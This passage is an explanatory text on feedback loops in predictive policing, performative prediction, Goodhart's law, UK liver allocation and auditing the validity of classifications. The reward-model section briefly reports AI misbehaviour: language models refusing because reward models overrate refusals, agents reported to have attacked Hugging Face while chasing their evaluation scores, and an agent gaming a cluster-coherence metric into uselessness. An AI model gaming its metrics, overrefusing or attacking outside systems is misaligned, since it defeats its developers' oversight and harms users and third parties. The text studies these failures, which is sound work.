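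Patrols can take a very long time to concentrate in the district with more crime. If that district starts with 40 records and the other with 60, a rough calculation that ignores luck suggests that it will catch up only after about 6,900 recorded crimes, which would take one officer nearly 180 years to record. When crime rates are close, the old records are therefore the bigger problem in practice. Patrols concentrate faster if crime rates differ more, if there are many officers, or if the software discards old records.

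Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for this by ignoring some of the crimes police discover, with a larger share ignored in the district that gets more patrols. The police keep each discovery with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In the first example, they would keep 40% of North's 60 discoveries and 60% of South's 40, which is 24 from each. The new data correctly show equal crime in the two districts, and North's share of the records falls from 60% to about 57% in the first month and keeps falling towards 50%.

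Crimes that residents report also reduce the feedback, because they enter the records no matter where police patrol. If the software gives equal weight to reported crimes and crimes police discover, the district that should get 52.4% of patrols gets 53.6% under the researchers' formula. The researchers stress that reports do not remove the feedback entirely, but in this case the remaining error is only 1.2 percentage points.

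All of this assumes that residents report crime, and officers find it, at rates that match the true ones. The researchers acknowledge considerable evidence against this. Suppose officers search twice as many people per visit in North and so record twice as many crimes there. The corrected system would then settle on sending two thirds of patrols to North, because the correction accounts for where officers go but not for what they do there.

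### Drug records in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated the problem in *To predict and serve?* by running PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. The company's software forecasts where crime will happen from the type, place and time of past crimes. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of invented residents who match the city's demographics.

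The police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, but estimated drug use varied little across the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. It reproduced the pattern already in the records, without any feedback. To simulate feedback, the researchers assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The algorithm then forecast a growing gap between the targeted areas and the rest.

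Critics objected that people don't always take drugs at home and that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), that about 65% of the records concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. She added that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. That is true, but the result depends on the 20% figure, which the researchers chose. Police did not use these forecasts to plan patrols, so the simulation shows how a feedback loop could develop but doesn't measure how often this happens.

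### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses evidence from real patrols, collected in a trial between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether they got boxes chosen by an algorithm or by a crime analyst, and the officers did not know which they had.

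The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the patrol boxes and days when an analyst did. Roughly twice as many arrests took place inside the boxes on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm had also picked places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar on both kinds of day in two divisions. In the third, the rate was lower on the algorithm's days, at 8.5% compared with 14.9% on the analyst's days.

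Because of the random draw, this is good evidence about the immediate effect of replacing an analyst with this algorithm, but much weaker evidence about whether either was fair. If the analysts already sent officers to minority neighbourhoods too often, the comparison would show no difference if the algorithm did the same. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests were already biased, and they had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to arrest.

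The trial was also poorly suited to detecting feedback, which builds up in the records over months. The analysts and the algorithm presumably used the same crime records, so any distortion caused by one day's patrols would have affected them both the next day. Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, disclose that they co-founded PredPol, so an independent trial would be valuable.

The Oakland and Los Angeles results conflict less than they seem to, because the algorithm used different data in each city. In Los Angeles it used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report. In Oakland it used drug crimes, which mostly enter the records because an officer looked for them. The Los Angeles researchers themselves say that pessimism may be warranted about systems that use data on arrests, or on crimes officers can choose whether to pursue.

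Patrols can also weaken the loop by deterring crime, because officers then find less crime in the places they visit most. An earlier analysis of the same trial estimated that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4% on average. An effect of that size would correct a 60–40 split only slowly.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Police can also forecast which people will be involved in violence. Lum and Isaac describe how, in 2013, a Chicago police commander went to the home of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old on the Strategic Subject List, and warned him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel had no record of violence and no recent contact with the police.

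The first version of the list estimated a person's risk of being killed from two numbers: how many people arrested with them later became homicide victims, and how many such victims were one co-arrest link further away. In March 2013 the police put 426 people on the list and let district commanders decide what to do about them. Most commanders told their officers to make contact.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated this pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The police would not choose people for the list at random, so the researchers compared people on the list with similar people who were not. Those on the list had more contact with the police but were no less likely to be shot or killed. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims in the following year were on the list.

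However, people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate is based on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group, with a margin of error from about 1.2 to 6.7 times. It was also the only significant result among several measures of gun violence, which makes it more likely to be a fluke.

If the effect is real, it may have arisen because, as the police said, they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The researchers thought this might have helped police catch more of the people responsible. But it would also make the list look better at predicting than it was. Suppose people on and off the list fire guns equally often, but detectives are twice as likely to catch a shooter who is on it. Checking the list against arrests would then make the people on it look twice as dangerous as everyone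 else.

Later versions of the Chicago police risk model predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or offender in a shooting, within 18 months. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reviewed the last two versions. Their inputs included a person's age at their latest arrest, arrests for violence and weapons offences, and incidents in which they had been shot or assaulted. One version also used drug arrests and gang affiliation, which police often record on weak evidence.

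The model scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, 399,412 people by July 2018. It gave no score to someone who had been shot but never arrested, even though it was supposed to find shooting victims too. It also counted arrests that never led to a conviction, so an innocent person's arrest could raise his score. A high score could lead to a police warning that exposed him to harsher charges if officers arrested him again. The Chicago Office of Inspector General did not measure how often this happened.

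Officers also misunderstood what a score meant. The police had identified 16.3% of people with scores as gang members, but one district commander said about 95% were members or associates. Combining likely victims and likely offenders in one category made such mistakes more dangerous, because a man at risk of being shot may need protection, and that risk is no reason to prosecute him. The police shut the programme down in November 2019.

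### Outcomes that nobody records

Even if flagged people are watched no more closely than others, the records can mislead by omitting those who weren't flagged. Ensign and colleagues point out that hiring software receives performance data only on applicants the employer hires. The data therefore never show that rejecting an applicant was a mistake, even if that person would have been excellent.

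Suppose a benefits agency has 50,000 claimants, investigates the 1,000 its software flags and finds 400 cheats. Its records contain no cheats among the other 49,000, because nobody has looked. If the agency retrains the software on these records and treats everyone it did not investigate as honest, the software will again learn not to flag the same kinds of people.

The agency can estimate how many cheats it is missing by investigating a random sample of unflagged people. If it checks 1,000 of the 49,000 and finds ten cheats, there are probably about 490 in the whole group. That is more than it found by following the flags, though an estimate based on ten cases has a wide margin of error. Britain's benefits department already mixes some low-risk requests for advances in with those its model flags, so it has some evidence of this kind.

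Random checks burden honest people, and in some settings they are risky. An employer would have to hire some applicants it expected to fail, and a court would have to release some defendants it considered dangerous. Random checks also don't help if investigators count honest mistakes as fraud.

### When a label changes the person

A classification can change the people classified as well as what officials know about them. The philosopher Ian Hacking (2007) used the term "looping effect" for the way a classification may interact with the people in it. In his London Review of Books essay *Making Up People*, he called such people "moving targets" because studying them changes them, so they are no longer quite the kind of people researchers set out to describe.

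If the police wrongly list a boy as a gang member and a college turns him away because of it, he may spend more time with other listed boys and come to think of himself as one of them. The label may then be accurate, though it was false when the police applied it. The listing may frighten another boy, who did belong to a gang, into leaving it, and the police would then appear to have been wrong about him. An auditor who looks at both boys a year later could therefore misjudge whether each label was accurate when the police applied it.

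Hacking's argument does not establish how large the effect is in any particular case. To measure it, researchers would need to compare people who were given the label with similar people who were not.

### Why a stable model can still be wrong

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. One example is a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it expects him to default, which makes default more likely.

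Let θ be a model's settings, D(θ) the data that result from using the model, and ℓ(Z; θ) its error on a case Z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ*).

No other model fits the data produced by using θ* better than θ* does. If the bank retrains a stable model on those data, it gets the same model back.

Suppose 4% of a group of borrowers would default at a bank's lowest interest rate. The bank charges more when it predicts a higher risk, and the higher rate adds half a percentage point to the true risk for each point of predicted risk. If the bank predicts that 10% will default, 9% do (4 + 10/2). It retrains its model and predicts 9%, and 8.5% default. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 8%, which matches the actual default rate.

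The bank's forecast is now exactly right, and retraining will not change it. But the high interest rate causes half the defaults. If the bank justifies the rate by saying that these people would struggle to repay an ordinary loan, its "high-risk" category overstates their risk of defaulting on such a loan by a factor of two.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error has a suitable mathematical form. In the bank's case, each round of retraining halves the distance to 8%. In the two districts with equal crime, however, an error never shrinks if the police use only last month's records, because moving one percentage point of patrols to North also moves one percentage point of recorded crime there. Every split is therefore stable, and police who send 90% of their patrols to North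 would see their forecast confirmed as fully as police who send half.

Choosing the model with the smallest error on the data it produces, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively optimal, would not help either. They illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the coin would land heads 70% of the time if predictions had no influence, but the stable model predicts 75% and the optimal model predicts 83%. The optimal model exaggerates the bias because a more extreme prediction makes the coin more predictable.

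A model that has stopped changing can still be wrong about the people it classifies, but stability has practical value. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that it prevents a loop in which developers keep updating a model because each update changes the data again.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that organisations should evaluate predictive systems as interventions, by their effects on decisions and outcomes as well as their accuracy. The bank could do this by offering its lowest rate to a random selection of the borrowers it considers high-risk. If only 4% of them defaulted, it would know that its higher rates were causing half the defaults among the rest.

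## Optimising a stand-in for the real goal

Some software only sorts the cases it is given, as a bank's risk model does with loan applicants. A proxy that is right about most of those cases gives mostly right results. Other software searches a large set of options for the ones that score highest on a proxy, such as the posts most likely to hold a user's attention or the answer a rater would like best. It returns only the top options, and an option can get there because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. The more options the software searches, the more overrated ones it will find.

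In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, saying that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The table applies them to an engineer who chooses sites for wind turbines by measuring the wind. The extremal and causal examples are adapted from the paper.

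| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also means choosing a lucky error | The site with the highest reading probably had an unusually windy week |
| Extremal | The proxy stops tracking the goal at extreme values | Above its design limit the instrument reads too low, so the stormiest sites look safer than they are |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy changes what made it informative | Many turbines in one windy area slow the wind there |
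| Adversarial | Somebody with different aims exploits the proxy | A landowner who wants the rent puts the instrument on his one exposed ridge |

Incentives can create the adversarial kind of failure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

### Why the top score is partly luck

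Suppose software searches for a good turbine blade by testing designs in a simulator. Let G be a design's true quality, N the simulator's error and M = G + N the score. G and N are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

If a design scores 4, its quality and its error must add up to 4. Since G and N have the same distribution, neither is likely to have contributed more than the other, so the expected value of each is 2. The general formula is

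E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)),

which gives 4 × 1/2 = 2. The winning design will probably disappoint the engineer, but searching harder still helps, because a higher score always means a higher expected quality.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to overcome, because the engineer can use the formula to discount each score. If some scores are more reliable than others, discounting can change which design the engineer should choose. A design that scores 3 in a better simulator, whose error has a variance of only 0.2, has an expected quality of 3/1.2 = 2.5, which makes it a better choice than the design that scored 4.

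### When searching harder makes things worse

Suppose the simulator also has a bug that gives one design in 10,000 a score of 20, whatever its quality. The table shows the expected quality of the top-scoring design.

| Designs searched | Without the bug | With the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

A small search rarely includes a design that triggers the scoring bug, but a search of 100,000 designs almost certainly does. The winning design then scores far higher than any design unaffected by the bug, although it is no better than one picked at random.

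The bug is a crude example of a heavy-tailed error, in which extreme errors are much more common than a normal distribution would predict. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the true values, a higher score among the top-scoring options goes with a lower true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the true value.

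A proxy is safe to optimise if its worst error is small. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, proves that if a proxy is never wrong by more than ε about any option, the top-scoring option is within 2ε of the best one available. This is because the proxy can overrate the winner by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε. But small errors on tested cases do not show that the worst error is small. For example, if a bug affects 1 in 10,000 designs, an engineer who checks 500 at random has a 95% chance of missing it.

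An adversary makes the worst errors more common. If suppliers learn about the bug and one design in 100 exploits it, a search of only 100 designs will pick a design that exploits it 63% of the time. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) adds that interacting agents can also cause such failures unintentionally.

### Allocating livers in Britain

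About 700 people in the UK are waiting for a liver transplant at any time, and 69 died waiting in one recent year, according to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Since March 2018, an algorithm has matched most livers from donors who died after brain death to individual patients nationwide. It was meant to gain more years of life from each liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

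The algorithm offers most of these livers to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score, which is

(expected days alive in the next five years with this liver) − (expected days alive in the same five years without it).

The five-year limit can reverse the ranking of two patients. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 30 years with a transplant and three without, while a 65-year-old would live ten years with a transplant and one without. The younger patient would gain 27 years and the older one nine. But if only the first five years count, the younger patient gains two years and the older one four, so the older patient gets the liver.

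Researchers applied the score to data on 1,808 patients from Scotland's transplant unit, combined with synthetic data. The table gives the median for each age group.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD, a standard scale) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
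| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The predictions with a transplant are almost equal because the score counts survival only up to five years (1,826 days), and both groups are close to that limit. The score therefore omits the decades that a younger patient may gain. Nearly all of the difference between the groups comes from the prediction that younger patients will live longer without a transplant. That prediction may be unreliable, because nobody observes how long a patient who received a transplant would have lived without one.

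*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) raised concerns about the algorithm's results and lack of transparency. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (Narayanan, Wang and colleagues) argued that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they are. The Scottish data support the slightly weaker claim that many younger patients needed a severity above 60 to reach a score that would probably bring an offer, while some older patients could reach it with a severity below 49, the minimum for joining the list.

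NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system is saving lives. There is a reasonable case for giving priority to someone who will die within months, since a patient who can wait may get a later liver. But new patients keep joining the list, and those with higher scores go ahead of younger patients who are already waiting. When the BBC reported on the system, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

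The evidence on deaths is mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports that between 6% and 12% of patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. The period under the scheme includes the pandemic, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against the algorithm. In the scheme's favour, death rates on the list became similar across age groups. However, the scheme's stated aim was to gain years of life, and a patient who dies at 30 usually loses more years than one who dies at 65.

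Officials updated the score's estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 they stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. Larger changes are now planned. In April 2025 patient charities asked for peer review of the algorithm and a review of how it weights age (PSC Support, *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response*, 2025). A review committee then drafted recommendations for an appeals process, a score based on need and a calculator that would let patients see their own priority (PSC Support, *NLOS*). It also recommended that a new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable. NHS Blood and Transplant announced in its *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 letter, would help lead its implementation.

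### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies mostly rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Engagement is a proxy for what people want to see, but people also linger on things that annoy them.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the proxy on 806 American users in February 2023, after publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see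 tweets like each one.

Overall, people rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Its political tweets were also more likely to express hostility towards the reader's political opponents, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

People in the study disliked only the political tweets the algorithm showed them, though the result is sometimes taken to apply to all the tweets it showed. The study compared two feeds at one moment, so it cannot show whether the gap widens as a company optimises harder for engagement. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The feelings they reported after each tweet may not last. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found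 no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political polarisation.

The researchers also built a feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. What people say they want is therefore a proxy too, and ranking by it could leave them hearing less from people they disagree with. The researchers reduced this problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility.

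### Reward models

Developers of language models can't ask a person to judge every answer a model produces in training. Instead, they ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. If the reward model scores refusals too highly, for example, this can contribute to the language model refusing requests it should answer.

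Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true quality of answers changes when the answers are optimised against a reward model. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers, optimised answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

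The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. One method of optimisation was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would produce (the square root of a quantity called KL divergence). The constant α reflects the early gains, and β how quickly the reward model's errors overtake them. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the answers are no better than they were at the start. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question and then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

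Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall is the extremal kind of failure. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because with normally distributed errors the true value would keep rising. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem.

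The gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out cases in which people prefer an answer that only looks right. The researchers also expected that their language models would not deliberately manipulate the reward model, because they were not capable enough. By contrast, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their evaluation was scored.

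Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It is less clear how much the fall depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for this, and examines how over-optimisation limits the performance developers can achieve.

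*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a similar failure in an AI agent that was improving a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of clusters. The agent raised its coherence score by making clusters smaller, until many at the deeper levels held a single item and the hierarchy was useless. The developers limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether the clusters were usable, but none of 15 runs met all three of their criteria. The developers concluded that the criteria conflicted, which further tuning by the agent would not have resolved.

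### When optimising a proxy still helps

Organisations have to use proxies because they can rarely measure what they want. Optimising a proxy is often worthwhile. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, answers improved before they got worse, and even with the bug, the best of 1,000 blade designs was much better than one picked at random.

The simplest precaution is to limit how far a system is optimised against the proxy. Knowing where to stop is difficult because the proxy's score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. Developers often penalise a language model for moving too far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve true quality at a given distance from the starting point.

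Using several measures helps if they fail in different ways. If the engineer averages four simulators with independent errors, the variance of the error falls from 1 to 1/4, and a design with an average score of 4 has an expected quality of 3.2 instead of 2. Four simulators with the same bug would be no safer than one. Likewise, a hospital that used cost as a stand-in for illness would gain little by adding the number of clinic visits, because both measures understate illness in patients who struggle to get care. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recommends combining a range of metrics with qualitative accounts. For search engines tuned to score well with a language-model judge, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends several metrics along with human relevance labels.

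New checks against the real goal are most useful when they focus on the top-scoring options. A random check of 500 designs would probably miss the simulator's bug, but building the ten top-scoring designs out of 100,000 would reveal it, because nearly all of them would have scored so highly because of the bug. For language models, developers can collect new human comparisons of the latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k such rounds would raise the final gold score by βd log k if α and β stay constant between rounds, an assumption they did not test. New comparisons also don't correct for answers that only look right, because raters would prefer those answers again.

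## Testing whether a category measures what it is meant to

The engineer choosing turbine blades could expose the simulator's bug by building the top-scoring designs and measuring how well they perform. Someone auditing a welfare category has no such clear result to check against, and must first work out what a correct decision would look like.

### Writing down what the category claims

Suppose a benefits agency pays 100,000 people on the condition that they live in the country, and it wants to stop paying those who have moved abroad. It flags anyone who has logged in to its payments website at least three times in the past 90 days, always from a foreign internet address. The rule flags 2,000 people.

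An auditor can begin without any data. She first writes down the construct, here "no longer lives in the country", and the action it must justify, here stopping the person's payments. "Is currently abroad" would be easier to check, but it wouldn't justify stopping payments to someone on a long visit abroad. She then writes out the operational definition in enough detail for a stranger to apply it, including how the agency decides that an internet address is foreign. Next she lists the kinds of people who could fit the construct but not the definition, or the reverse.

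| | Meets the definition | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Has moved abroad | An emigrant who keeps logging in | An emigrant whose brother logs in for her |
| Still lives in the country | A man whose employer's network runs through another country, or a woman nursing her father abroad for ten weeks | Most claimants |

Sometimes the auditor can reject a definition from the list alone. If a third of claimants worked for companies with foreign networks, the auditor would not need a statistical test. More often, the list shows only that mistakes are possible, and the auditor needs evidence of how common they are.

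### Five kinds of evidence

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence that a measurement is valid, and Coston and colleagues adapted many of their ideas to predictive software. The weakest kind of evidence is face validity, which means only that a measure looks right, as foreign logins look like a sign of living abroad. A measure that fails this check is invalid, but one that passes may still be invalid.

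**Content.** The definition should cover every part of the construct. Living somewhere usually involves a home, a family or job, and an intention to stay, while a login shows only where an internet connection appeared to be. In *Representation Fidelity*, Elstner and Potthast (2026) describe a similar gap in a German form for deciding care allowances, which rates people's independence in daily activities on a four-point scale. The form works poorly for people whose illness comes and goes, because their independence varies from week to week.

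To have **convergent validity**, the flag should agree with other measures of the same thing, such as whether the person has given the tax authority a foreign address. Agreement supports the flag only if the two measures go wrong for different reasons. If the tax authority also guesses addresses from logins, both sets of records will wrongly show that the man with the foreign office network has emigrated.

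A second measure can reveal a fault more reliably than it can rule one out. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) works out what a proxy can show about whether a score means the same thing for two groups. Suppose that renters and homeowners with the same number of foreign logins leave their family doctor's list at different rates, and that renting does not affect how likely an emigrant, or a resident, is to leave the list. The two groups must then differ in how often they have emigrated. If they leave the list at the same rate, they may still differ in how often they have emigrated, because few emigrants may tell their doctor.

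**Discriminant validity** means that the category does not measure something else. People born abroad may log in while visiting relatives, so the flag could partly measure who has family in another country. Coston and colleagues note that psychologists have struggled to show that tests of social intelligence measure something distinct from mental alertness, because the scores correlate highly.

A category has **predictive validity** if it forecasts later events that the construct would lead to. If the flagged claimants have really moved, few of them should see a local doctor over the next year. In Allegheny County, researchers studied a score for the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home. Children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital later with an injury, so the researchers argued that removal was a reasonable proxy for harm. Predictive validity is harder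 to judge if the agency has already acted, because losing the benefit may itself drive a family to stay with relatives abroad.

**Consequential.** The auditor should also look at what happens once the agency uses the category. Honest claimants might stop checking their payments while travelling, and emigrants might learn to route their connections through a server at home. The agency would then detect fewer emigrants each year with the same rule. Some psychologists consider such effects separate from validity, but the agency has to know about them either way.

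### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct evidence comes from checking whether some of the people were classified correctly. The auditor draws 200 of the 2,000 flagged claimants at random. Reviewers then investigate each one using leases, school records and an interview, because they need evidence that the rule doesn't use.

Suppose they find that 80 of the 200 have moved abroad. Precision in the sample is 40%, and the margin of error is

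1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points. The precision of the whole list is therefore probably between 33% and 47%. This is enough to reject the rule if the agency needs 80% precision before it stops a payment, but not if it needs 45%. To halve the margin, the auditor would need four times as many cases.

Some investigations will end without an answer. If the reviewers cannot trace 30 of the other 120 people, precision in the sample could be anywhere between 40%, if none of the 30 had moved, and 55%, if all of them had. An agency that counts untraced people as having moved would report 55%.

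The overall figure can also hide a group for whom the rule works much worse. Suppose 50 of the 200 live near a border, where phones often connect to a foreign network, and only five of those 50 have moved. Precision is 10% for them and 50% for everyone else. Exempting the border area would remove 45 of the 120 unconfirmed flags and lose only five of the 80 correct ones. An auditor who compares dozens of groups will find some that look bad by chance, so she should check a surprising result on a fresh sample.

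As with benefit fraud, reviewers can estimate how many emigrants the rule misses only by sampling the 98,000 claimants it did not flag. If they investigate 1,000 and find five emigrants, there are probably about 490 in the whole group. The rule would then catch 800 of 1,290 emigrants, or 62%. Because this estimate relies on only five cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 41% to 83%. Even if the reviewers had found no emigrants, there could still be almost 300 among the 98,000.

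Reviewers' mistakes matter much more among the unflagged claimants. Suppose reviewers wrongly decide that one resident in 100 has moved. That adds about one false case to the flagged sample but about ten to the unflagged sample, tripling the estimate of missed emigrants. A second review of every apparent emigrant in the unflagged sample would catch many of these mistakes. The auditor can also mix the two samples so reviewers don't know whom the rule flagged.

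She can make better use of the reviewers' time by sampling more people from just below the threshold, such as those with two foreign logins, because missed emigrants are probably more common there. She then has to weight the results so that these people count only in proportion to their share of all claimants.

### A test for predicting the wrong thing

In some settings, reviewers can't discover the truth about any case. A law school that wants applicants who will thrive has no definitive record of thriving, even for its graduates. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test that needs only proxies.

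The auditor chooses one or more permissible proxies, which are imperfect but reasonable stand-ins for the construct, and an impermissible proxy, which the score should not predict. In Coston's law school example, the permissible proxies are first-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar exam, and the impermissible ones are gender and race. The score is allowed to predict race to some extent, since race and academic success may be correlated for historical reasons, but it has to predict race less well than it predicts every permissible proxy.

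A score designed to predict grades is not on the right scale for predicting race, so the auditor first calibrates it for each outcome separately. Using data held back for this purpose, she fits a curve that turns each score into a probability of high grades, another that turns it into a probability of passing the bar, and so on. She then measures how wrong these probabilities are with a loss function ℓ, which is larger for worse forecasts. Let Z be the impermissible proxy, Y₁ to Yₘ the permissible ones, and p the calibrated probability for each. The requirement is

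E[ℓ(Z, p_Z)] > E[ℓ(Yⱼ, pⱼ)] for every j.

To test this with several permissible proxies, Coston ranks each person's losses from smallest to largest and averages the rank of the impermissible proxy. She then shuffles each person's losses many times to see how high that average could get by chance. The score passes only if the real average is clearly higher. If the score predicts the impermissible proxy as well as the others, it has at most a 5% chance of passing. An auditor who tests several models or several impermissible proxies needs stricter thresholds, because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck.

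Coston trained a simple model to predict whether a law student's first-year grades would be above the median, using test scores and undergraduate grades. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people. A second model, trained to hide race, did not pass for race either. The data recorded race only as white or non-white.

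Much of the race result may reflect the fact that 93% of the people in the data were white. Even a score that contains no information would fail the test for race. After calibration, it would give everyone a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades, so it would forecast race better than grades for every white person, or 93% of the sample. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, it would average 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades.

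Coston argues that separate calibration removes distortions caused by how common each outcome is. Separate calibration corrects probabilities that are too high or too low overall, but an outcome true of nearly everyone is still easier to forecast than one true of half. The auditor could allow for this by measuring how much the score improves each forecast over giving everyone the same probability.

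There is separate evidence that the first model's scores reveal race. Given one white and one non-white person, the model gives the white person the higher score 89% of the time. Given one person with above-median first-year grades and one without, it ranks them correctly only 63% of the time. These figures don't depend on how common each outcome is. The evidence against the model trained to hide race is weaker. Its scores correlated less with race (0.10) than with grades or bar passage (0.14 to 0.21), so its failure may be due mostly to the make-up of the sample.

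Coston also tested COMPAS, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy. The test did not establish discriminant validity for race or for age (whether the defendant was under 25). For race, the p-value was 0.0255 and the threshold, corrected for two tests, was 0.025. A miss that small is weak evidence against COMPAS. Passing would not have shown that COMPAS was sound either, because a score can predict re-arrest better than it predicts race even when re-arrest is a poor measure of crime. The data also covered only defendants whom judges had released, although the tool is meant to assess all defendants.

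Failing the test is inconclusive. The score may be measuring the wrong thing, or the sample may be too small to show that it isn't. A critic therefore cannot cite a failure as proof that a system measures race, but an agency that wants to act on the score still lacks evidence it ought to have. Coston recommends collecting more data first and then re-examining what the model is supposed to predict. Training one model after another until one passes would defeat the purpose of the test.

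### Comparing several targets

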